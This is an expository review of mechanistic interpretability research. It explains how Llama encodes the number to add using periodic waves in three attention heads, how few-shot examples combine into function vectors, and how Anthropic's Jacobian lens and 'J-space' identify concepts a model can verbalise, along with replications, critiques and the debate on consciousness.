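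The three heads clearly matter, but the model still has 43% accuracy without them. With no information about k, it would have to guess among 30 values and be right about 3% of the time. Other components must therefore supply k in many prompts, so Hu and colleagues go too far in saying that the ability is localised to "just three attention heads".

### Six directions in each head

Hu and colleagues applied PCA to the 30 averages h₁, …, h₃₀ of each of the three heads. For each head, six directions in its 128-dimensional space contained 97% of the variance. When they projected each head's averages onto its six directions before adding them up, accuracy was 76%, compared with 79% without the projection.

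Thirty points can span up to 29 dimensions after centring, so six dimensions is well below the limit. But the averages differ only in k, so this analysis would not detect other directions in which a head's output may vary, for example with the query.

The coordinates on the first five components rise and fall in partly regular waves when plotted against k. Since the principal axes need not be the meaningful ones, Hu and colleagues looked for linear combinations of the six coordinates that follow pure sine waves. They tried many periods and phases and found six waves that fit well, with periods of 2, 5, 10, 10, 25 and 50. The same periods fit all three heads.

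The table shows how such a code would represent a few values of k. Each entry is cos(2πk/T) for a wave of period T, except for the second wave of period 10, which uses sin(2πk/10). The fitted waves have their own phases, which the table ignores for simplicity.

| k | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 10 (sine) | T = 25 | T = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.19 | 0.64 |
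| 17 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | −0.43 | −0.54 |
| 27 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | −0.95 | 0.88 | −0.97 |
| 28 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.95 | 0.73 | −0.93 |

The first four coordinates are the same for 7, 17 and 27, because their periods, 2, 5 and 10, all divide ten. These coordinates give the units digit, 7, and the last two distinguish 27 from 7 and 17. A rough indication of size is enough for this, since the three numbers are ten apart. Going from 27 to 28 barely changes the last two coordinates but reverses the sign of two of the first four.

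The evidence for periodicity is much stronger for the short waves than for the long ones. Between 1 and 30, a wave of period 10 repeats three times, but a wave of period 50 completes little more than half a cycle, and many smooth functions of k would look much the same over that range. Feucht and colleagues reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 for ordinary addition in Llama-3.1-8B. The short periods here match theirs exactly, but the long ones match only in part. The helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to numbers also used periods of 2, 5 and 10.

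Adding k does not require periodic features. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) reports on a transformer with two layers and one head per layer, trained from scratch only to add k. The model's task vectors for up to 16 values of k lay on a line, with more than 99.9% of their variance in the first principal component. Mixing the vectors for the smallest and largest k made the model add a value in between.

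The wave code would not allow this. The midpoint between the vectors for 7 and 17 would have to represent 12, but its first four coordinates still indicate a units digit of 7, which is opposite 2 on the circle with period 10. Llama presumably uses waves because it already represents numbers that way, whereas the small model used numbers only for this task.

### Tests of the units digit and the size

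Hu and colleagues call the span of the four directions with periods 2, 5 and 10 the unit subspace, and the span of the other two the magnitude subspace. To test the unit subspace, they projected the best head's averages onto it. The model then usually got the units digit right, even for values of k where the full answer was often wrong. When they removed the unit subspace instead, the model often got the units digit wrong, and these errors accounted for nearly all its wrong answers.

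This is good evidence that the subspace carries the units digit, but weaker evidence that it carries only that digit, because an answer with the wrong units digit is wrong even if the tens digit is right.

Hu and colleagues repeat both tests in the appendix for the magnitude subspace and for the other two heads. They report that the results support the link between the magnitude subspace and the tens digit. The evidence was somewhat weaker for the head in layer 13, which was also the least accurate of the three when used alone.

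Contrary to one prediction, removing the direction with period 2, which should encode whether k is odd or even, caused few errors. The direction is probably redundant, because the two waves of period 10 already determine the units digit and therefore the parity. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that parity is easy to get right because a random guess succeeds half the time, but guessing would also make half the answers wrong.

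### Tracing k back to the examples

The heads write k at the last token, but the information must come from the examples. A head's output is a sum over tokens, weighted by attention, so one can calculate how much each token contributes. With z_t for the vector that the head reads at token t, α_t for the last token's attention weight on t, and OV for the value-output product, the output on a prompt p is

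h(p) = Σ α_t OV z_t.

Let W be the projector onto the head's six-dimensional subspace. Multiplying both sides by W gives

W h(p) = Σ α_t W OV z_t,

because a matrix can be applied to each term of a sum separately. The identity is exact for every prompt and would hold for any projector. It divides each token's contribution into the attention weight α_t and the extracted vector W OV z_t, and both can be measured.

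Hu and colleagues measured the attention weights and extracted vectors on a prompt whose examples followed different rules, such as 12→39 (add 27) and then 40→45 (add 5). Both the weights and the lengths of the vectors were largest at the tokens for y, the outputs of the examples. To find out what these vectors represent, they took the inner product of each one with the projected averages for k = 1, …, 30, all scaled to length one. The inner product was always highest at k = y − x for that example. So 12→39 contributes a vector for 27 and 40→45 contributes one for 5. If the attention weights were 0.3 and 0.1, their combined contribution would be 0.3 times the first vector plus 0.1 times the second.

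Mixed rules matter because, if every example added 27, the token for one output could have gotten the 27 from earlier examples. In the mixed prompt, only 40→45 indicates a 5.

The identity also shows that the head doesn't do the subtraction. Combining two varying numbers in a wave code means multiplying their coordinates, as on the weekday circle, and OV can't compute these products because it is linear and acts on one token at a time. Earlier layers must compute the difference and store it at the token for y, and the head then collects the results. How the earlier layers compute the difference is still unknown. The published measurements cover the best head and one randomly chosen prompt.

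### Do later examples correct earlier ones?

If each example contributes a noisy vector for k, adding up several should reduce the noise. Hu and colleagues argue that the model also corrects itself, with later examples counteracting an error in an earlier one. For each k, they took 100 prompts and measured how strongly the vector z_t at each of the five outputs points along h_k. They computed the correlation between these strengths for each of the ten pairs of examples. Averaged over all k, the negative correlations added up to −2.01 and the positive ones to 0.27, which they interpret as evidence of self-correction.

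The correlations are large enough to matter. If the five strengths have the same variance σ², the variance of their sum is

σ²(5 + 2(0.27 − 2.01)) = 1.52σ²,

compared with 5σ² if the examples were independent. The total is therefore much steadier than simple addition would make it.

This does not show that later examples correct earlier errors. The measurement covers only the strength along the right direction, so a low value can mean either a weak signal or a wrong one. Later examples may add less when an earlier one has already made the rule clear. The strengths are also measured in the stream before the head's value-output product acts on it, so they may differ from what the head finally copies. Settling the question would require inserting an error into one example's vector and checking whether the later vectors change to oppose it. Hu and colleagues did not run this test, and they leave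 the mechanism unresolved.

### Function vectors as weighted sums

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, studied how examples combine in other tasks, such as naming a country's capital, mostly in Gemma-2-2B. They computed a function vector v for each individual prompt. To get the contribution v_i of example i, they blocked the last token's attention to all the other examples. They then fitted

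v ≈ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_n v_n,

with one weight for each position, shared by a whole batch of prompts. The fitted vectors had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the real ones, and the average R² was at least 0.875. Adding a fitted vector to a prompt without examples had most of the effect of the real one.

Part of this result follows from the identity. Suppose that example i receives a total attention weight of A_i in the full prompt. When the last token can attend only to that example, its weights are rescaled to add up to 1, so 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. If nothing else changes, the head's output is then

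v_i = Σ (α_t / A_i) OV z_t,

where the sum runs over the tokens of example i, and the full output is exactly Σ A_i v_i. (This ignores the attention to the query.) The surprising part is that the same weights work for different prompts and that several heads can share them.

The weights do depend on how informative the examples are. Wang and colleagues built prompts in which two thirds of the examples fit more than one rule, such as "cut→cut", which could illustrate either the past tense or copying. The function-vector heads attended more to the unambiguous examples, especially when the examples could also attend to one another. In one set of prompts with ten examples, the three unambiguous ones received 32% of the heads' attention to the examples when the examples could not attend to one another, and 61% when they could. The researchers swapped queries, keys and values between the two conditions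 and found that most of the improvement in the function vectors came from the queries and keys.

In the addition task, every example determines k completely, so weighting some examples more than others is less useful. But the experiment suggests testing for self-correction by blocking attention between examples. If the model's processing of later examples depends on earlier ones, this should remove the negative correlations.

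Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* that a task vector acts like a single example, formed as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. This works for addition because combining examples can preserve the rule. The average of 10→37 and 20→47, for instance, is 15→42, which also shows that k is 27. A single example can't convey every rule, so they predicted that task vectors would fail for mappings of high rank, in which different inputs need many independent pieces of information. Tests on language models confirmed the prediction.

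### Learning a task as estimating a few coordinates

Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, offer a statistical reason to expect small subspaces. In their model, each example is a vector x with d entries and an output y = w·x, and the learner has to infer w. The possible tasks differ only within a subspace of r dimensions, so

w = Uβ and y = β·(Uᵀx),

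where the columns of U span the subspace and β contains r numbers. A learner that knows U has to estimate only r numbers instead of d.

Tang and colleagues analysed ridge regression, which fits w to the examples with a penalty on its length and does not know U. They prove that its prediction for a query x is exactly

(Uᵀx)·β̂ + leakage,

where β̂ is the estimate that one would get from the r relevant coordinates alone. The leakage arises when irrelevant coordinates happen to correlate with relevant ones in the examples. Suppose that y is twice the first coordinate, the second coordinate is irrelevant, and the only example is x = (1, 1) with y = 2. With a very small penalty, ridge regression divides the credit equally and finds w = (1, 1). For the query (1, 3) it predicts 4 instead of 2, so the leakage is 2. Under the assumptions of the theorem, the error in β̂ depends on r and not on d, and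 both errors shrink as the number of examples grows.

The theorem is about regression, and Tang and colleagues present its application to transformers as a hypothesis. They tested it on Llama-3-8B with 34 factual relations, such as country and capital, and 12 examples per prompt. They also used corrupted prompts, in which the examples no longer followed a consistent relation. At layer 30, they found the directions that covary most with the target outputs and kept the 73 that accounted for 98% of the squared covariance. They then copied parts of the activation at the query from the clean prompt into the corrupted one.

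| Part copied from the clean prompt | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole activation | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| 73-dimensional subspace | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

With intact examples, accuracy was 66.0%. In another test, Tang and colleagues replaced the activation's component in the subspace with the component from a prompt about the same entity but a different relation. The model then gave the answer for the new relation in 58.8% of cases, compared with 2.3% when they used a random subspace of the same dimension and 3.3% when they used one fitted to unrelated tasks.

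The 73 dimensions evidently carry most of the effect, but they may encode the answer instead of the task. Layer 30 is close to the end of a 32-layer model, and both runs concern the same entity, so the copied part could contain "Paris". The size of the subspace also suggests this. If the target outputs recorded only which of the 34 relations applied, their covariance with the activations would have rank at most 34, so the subspace must also reflect finer differences between outputs. Function vectors avoid this problem because researchers average them over many queries before adding them to a new query's activations.

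The r in the theory also measures something different from the six dimensions that Hu and colleagues found. Only one number varies in the addition task, so r would be 1, and the small transformer trained only on this task did represent that number along a single line. Llama-3-8B uses six dimensions per head for the same number because it encodes k in a way that separates the units digit from the size.

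## Do the concepts a model can put into words have a subspace of their own?

Each subspace described so far belongs to one variable or one kind of task. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic proposed a broader structure, a common format for the concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it says them. They found this format by measuring how activations affect later words, and they call it the J-space, although it isn't a subspace.

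### The Jacobian lens

Suppose someone slightly changes the residual stream after layer ℓ at token t. The final residual-stream vectors at t and at later tokens t′ then change too, and for small changes the relationship is linear. The Jacobian, ∂h_final,t′/∂h_ℓ,t, is the matrix that describes it. Each entry gives the change in one final coordinate per unit of change in one earlier coordinate. Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens and over pairs of positions:

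J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, with t′ ≥ t.

To read an activation h, the Jacobian lens (J-lens) replaces all the remaining layers with this one matrix and then applies the model's usual last steps:

softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h)),

where norm is the final normalisation and W_U is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. The result is a ranked list of tokens. The rows of W_U J_ℓ are the J-lens vectors, so every token in the vocabulary has its own direction at every layer.

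Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general effect on the model's output from its effect in one context. Suppose a small push along some direction raises the score of "spider" by 1 in every prompt, and that of "eight" by 2 in the one prompt in a thousand that contains a question about legs. The average effect on "eight" is 0.002, so the lens labels the direction "spider".

Two older methods have a similar form. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding to an intermediate activation. This amounts to replacing J_ℓ with the identity matrix, which is reasonable in late layers but not in early ones, where the model uses different coordinates. The tuned lens uses a linear map and a constant for each layer, trained to match the model's final prediction. Training picks up anything that correlates with that prediction, so the tuned lens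 tends to show a likely answer instead of the steps that lead to it.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the three lenses on a question whose answer was "red", by way of the planet Mars. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in successive layers. The logit lens found "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers but gave fragments such as "vah" below them. The tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards. (The study numbers layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth.)

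On all six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts, the J-lens recovered those concepts best, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two of the sets. It was worse at predicting the next token than both the logit lens and the tuned lens, which is trained for that task. *J-Space* (2026) shows a similar difference in the 34-layer Gemma-3-4b. For the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while "spider" became visible in the logit lens only after layer 26.

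### A union of cones

A model has more tokens than residual-stream dimensions, so the J-lens vectors may span the entire stream. A projector onto their span would then keep everything. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many vectors can contribute at once. The J-space contains every sum

c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + c_k v_k, with no c below zero,

where the v's are any k of the J-lens vectors and k is usually at most 25. Each choice of k vectors gives a cone, and the J-space is the union of all these cones.

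The vectors a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87) and c = (−0.5, −0.87) have length one, lie 120 degrees apart and span the plane. With k = 1, however, their J-space consists of only three rays from the origin. It isn't a subspace, because it contains 2a and b but not their sum, (1.5, 0.87), and it contains a but not −a.

The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in the J-space, which for (1.5, 0.87) is (1.5, 0). The remainder is (0, 0.87). The component doesn't include b, even though b was one of the two vectors used to build the activation, because b is at right angles to the activation. With k = 2, each pair of vectors fills a 120-degree wedge, and the three wedges cover the whole plane. Every activation then belongs to the J-space, so the definition is informative only if k is small.

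To choose k, Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one helped less than a random direction would. In the middle layers, the median number of vectors was about 25. Those vectors explained at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what a random control set explained.

The J-lens vectors come closest to forming a low-dimensional subspace in the first third of the model, where the readouts are mostly noise. In the middle layers, where the readouts become meaningful, the vectors spread out over most of the stream. In an invited response to the paper, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache and their colleagues likewise describe the J-space as "not even a linear subspace, but a sparse subframe".

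### Swapping the two parts of a concept

To compare the J-space with the rest of the stream, Gurnee and colleagues computed a vector for each of many concepts. They recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into a J-space part, which is a sum of 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6% to 7% of the vector's variance.

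This percentage means little by itself, because in a space of 4,096 dimensions the best 16 of 128,000 random directions would also capture about 6% of an arbitrary vector. (Anthropic has not published the corresponding sizes for Claude.) The case for the J-space therefore depends on interventions.

In one test, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the vector for the chosen item with the vector for another item and counted how often the new item reached the model's top five outputs. A second test used 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6. For this test, the concept vectors came from prompts that implied the same intermediate concept in different ways. Their J-space part used 25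 J-lens vectors and held about 10% to 15% of the variance.

| Part swapped | New item in top five | New answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-lens coordinates held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The result of the naming test is less surprising given that J-lens vectors are by construction the directions that make a model say particular words. Gurnee and colleagues rescaled every change in this test to the same length, although the J-space part of a concept vector is normally about a quarter as long as the remainder. The comparison therefore measures each part's effect per unit of length, not how much each part normally contributes. The 0% also largely follows from the design. In the last layers, J-lens vectors nearly coincide with unembedding vectors, so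 holding a word's coordinate fixed at every layer keeps its final score nearly fixed.

The questions with an intermediate step provide better evidence, because the concept that changes is not the word the model has to say. The vector for "spider" might contain a little of "eight", so Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers' vectors directly. Swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses "spider" before it has computed "eight". However, the remainder still changed 28% of the answers.

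A concept in a common format should be usable for many purposes. In prompts about France, replacing the concept "France" with "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. Across 16 such functions of countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 at double strength. The failures were concentrated among concepts that were only weakly present in the lens before the swap, particularly numbers.

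### Tasks that survive without the J-space

Some information that a model uses does not appear in its J-space. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with a fixed line width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties had no effect. When the model was asked how long the lines were, number tokens appeared and the same swap changed its answer. The six-dimensional counting curve that an earlier study found in Claude 3.5 Haiku may therefore lie in a subspace that the model uses without being ready to describe its contents, although the two experiments concern different models.

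Language shows a similar division. When "French" was swapped in for "Spanish", Sonnet 4.5 said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

For a broader test, the researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, across a band of layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens to avoid deleting its answer. Removing vectors across the widest band reduced accuracy on questions with an intermediate step to near zero. On ordinary text, the removal changed most next-token predictions much less. Performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage was almost unaffected, but performance on translation, summaries, sonnets and open trivia questions fell well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance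 on school mathematics problems fell less when the model wrote out its steps.

Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as a difference between automatic and flexible processing. But most of the tasks the model still did well offer the answer in the prompt or allow only a few labels, whereas the tasks it did badly require it to produce its own words. Since the J-lens selects directions by their effect on words, the results may partly reflect this difference in how the tasks are answered. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need the J-space.

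The J-space has this role only between about layers 38 and 92. In earlier layers the readouts are noisy, and in later ones they mostly show the next token. An experiment that does not rely on the lens supports the lower boundary. The researchers blended the input embeddings of two countries and varied the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the blend changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

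### Concepts longer than a token

The lens has vectors only for single-token concepts, so "blackmail" appears as "black" and a reader has to guess the rest. The readout is also an unordered list, so it can contain "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. Gurnee and colleagues could not interpret the top tokens at some positions.

To cover longer words, they had a model write passages that end just before a given word w, and averaged the activations at that point. The word's vector is then

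t_w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ),

where μ_w is this average, μ and Σ are the mean and covariance over all passages, and λ is a small constant. This is the regularised linear discriminant for separating contexts where the model is about to say w from other contexts. A result called Stein's lemma connects it to the J-lens. If activations x are normally distributed, then any smooth function g satisfies

average of ∇g(x) = Σ⁻¹ × average of g(x)(x − μ).

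If g is the probability of saying w, the left side is approximately what the J-lens measures, and the right side points along the discriminant. In this ideal case, a method based on derivatives and one based on class averages find the same direction. Real activations are not normally distributed, and the discriminant version sometimes gives the answer early, as the tuned lens does. But it worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens did much worse on longer words.

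### Replications on open models

Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reports a partial replication on Qwen3.6-27B in the invited commentary. Anthropic had given Nanda's group an advance draft. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and the tests with multilingual prompts and typing errors worked. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of experimental error or a less capable model. On questions with an intermediate step, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related for the test to separate.

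Nanda nevertheless finds the evidence for some shared store of intermediate results convincing, and regards the J-lens as an approximation to it. From the original paper's comparisons, Nanda attributes most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens to its inclusion of later tokens. For example, "basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Michael Jordan" but likely to appear soon afterwards.

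Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, also used Qwen3.6-27B, along with two models that run the same layers several times. In all three, they found verbalisable concepts that they could steer. The averaged Jacobian weakened with distance, because responses point in different directions for different prompts and cancel when averaged. Across 39 layers of Qwen, the transported activation matched the model's top prediction only 2% of the time, but in a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the concept "Italy" was still detectable across the same 39 layers. A few directions apparently have a consistent effect across prompts, while the effects of most others average out.

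Results can depend on how one reads the lens. Two of Wang and Reid's findings, based on the top eight tokens, disappeared when they used sparse sums of J-lens vectors instead. In one case, removing one direction had no effect, but removing ten did.

In *Models are blind outside the J-space, NLAs aren't*, Viswanath split concept vectors at layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part contained 6.1% of their squared length. This is close to Anthropic's figure, but Viswanath used 200 directions instead of 16, so the agreement may be a coincidence. When Viswanath added each part to the activations separately, the model reported the J-space part and denied noticing the remainder, which still influenced its behaviour. These results suggest that the J-space has a special role in what the model reports but is not the only part of the activations that the model uses.

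### Directions that the activations never take

A Jacobian describes the effect of small changes in every direction, including directions in which a model's activations never vary. Suppose all activations lie on the line (x, 0). The functions x and x + 5y are equal everywhere on this line, but their derivatives are (1, 0) and (1, 5). A lens built from derivatives would therefore give different readings for two networks that compute these functions, even though their outputs match on every activation that occurs.

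Mackey and colleagues, whose tangent-space test separates straight from curved features, apply the same projection to the Jacobian:

average of J = average of J P_T + average of J P_N.

P_T keeps the directions along the activation manifold, and P_N keeps those at right angles to it. The tangent term depends only on what the network does with activations on the manifold. Let f be the network's smooth map from activations to outputs, and let B be any matrix that sends to zero every direction tangent to the manifold at almost every point. They prove that another smooth map equals f on the whole manifold but has an average normal term that differs from f's by exactly B. In the example of the line, (1, 0) is tangent everywhere, so only the second entry of the derivative can change. On a circle, no direction is tangent everywhere, so the averaged Jacobian could be any matrix.

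J-lens readouts can therefore be altered without changing the model's outputs. But the theorem covers smooth functions in general, and a trained transformer can't implement all of them. Training also shapes how a network behaves near its usual activations, so the normal term may still be informative.

Keeping only the tangent term, the obvious remedy, made the J-lens substantially worse at finding intermediate concepts in three open models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Mackey and colleagues had expected the tangent term to contain most of the useful signal, because projecting the activations themselves had improved the readings in Qwen2.5-7B, but much of it came from the normal term. In the middle and late layers, the tangent parts of the Jacobians differed so much between inputs that they largely cancelled in the average, although they were not unusually small for individual inputs. The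 J-lens therefore works partly because of how the network responds to activations that it doesn't normally produce, and nobody has yet explained why that response is so informative.

### Access and experience

Gurnee and colleagues took the word "workspace" from a theory of the human brain, in which information becomes consciously accessible when many specialised systems can read it. They claim that a model has access to certain contents, meaning that it can report them and use them in reasoning. They take no position on subjective experience, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) states that the results do not show whether Claude feels anything.

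The commentators disagree about how closely access and experience are related. On Dehaene and Naccache's theory, being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. They see the J-space as strong evidence for this kind of availability, but point out that Claude lacks a body, lasting memories of events and the brain's sustained recurrent activity. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, who study possible AI consciousness, consider it an open question whether access is enough for experience. They think the results justify only a modest increase in the probability that language models have experiences.

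The J-space seems to affect how Claude writes about anyone's experience, not just its own. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens vectors in layers 38 to 54, Claude used flat, mechanical language to describe both its own stream of consciousness and a person opening a letter from someone they had not heard from in years.
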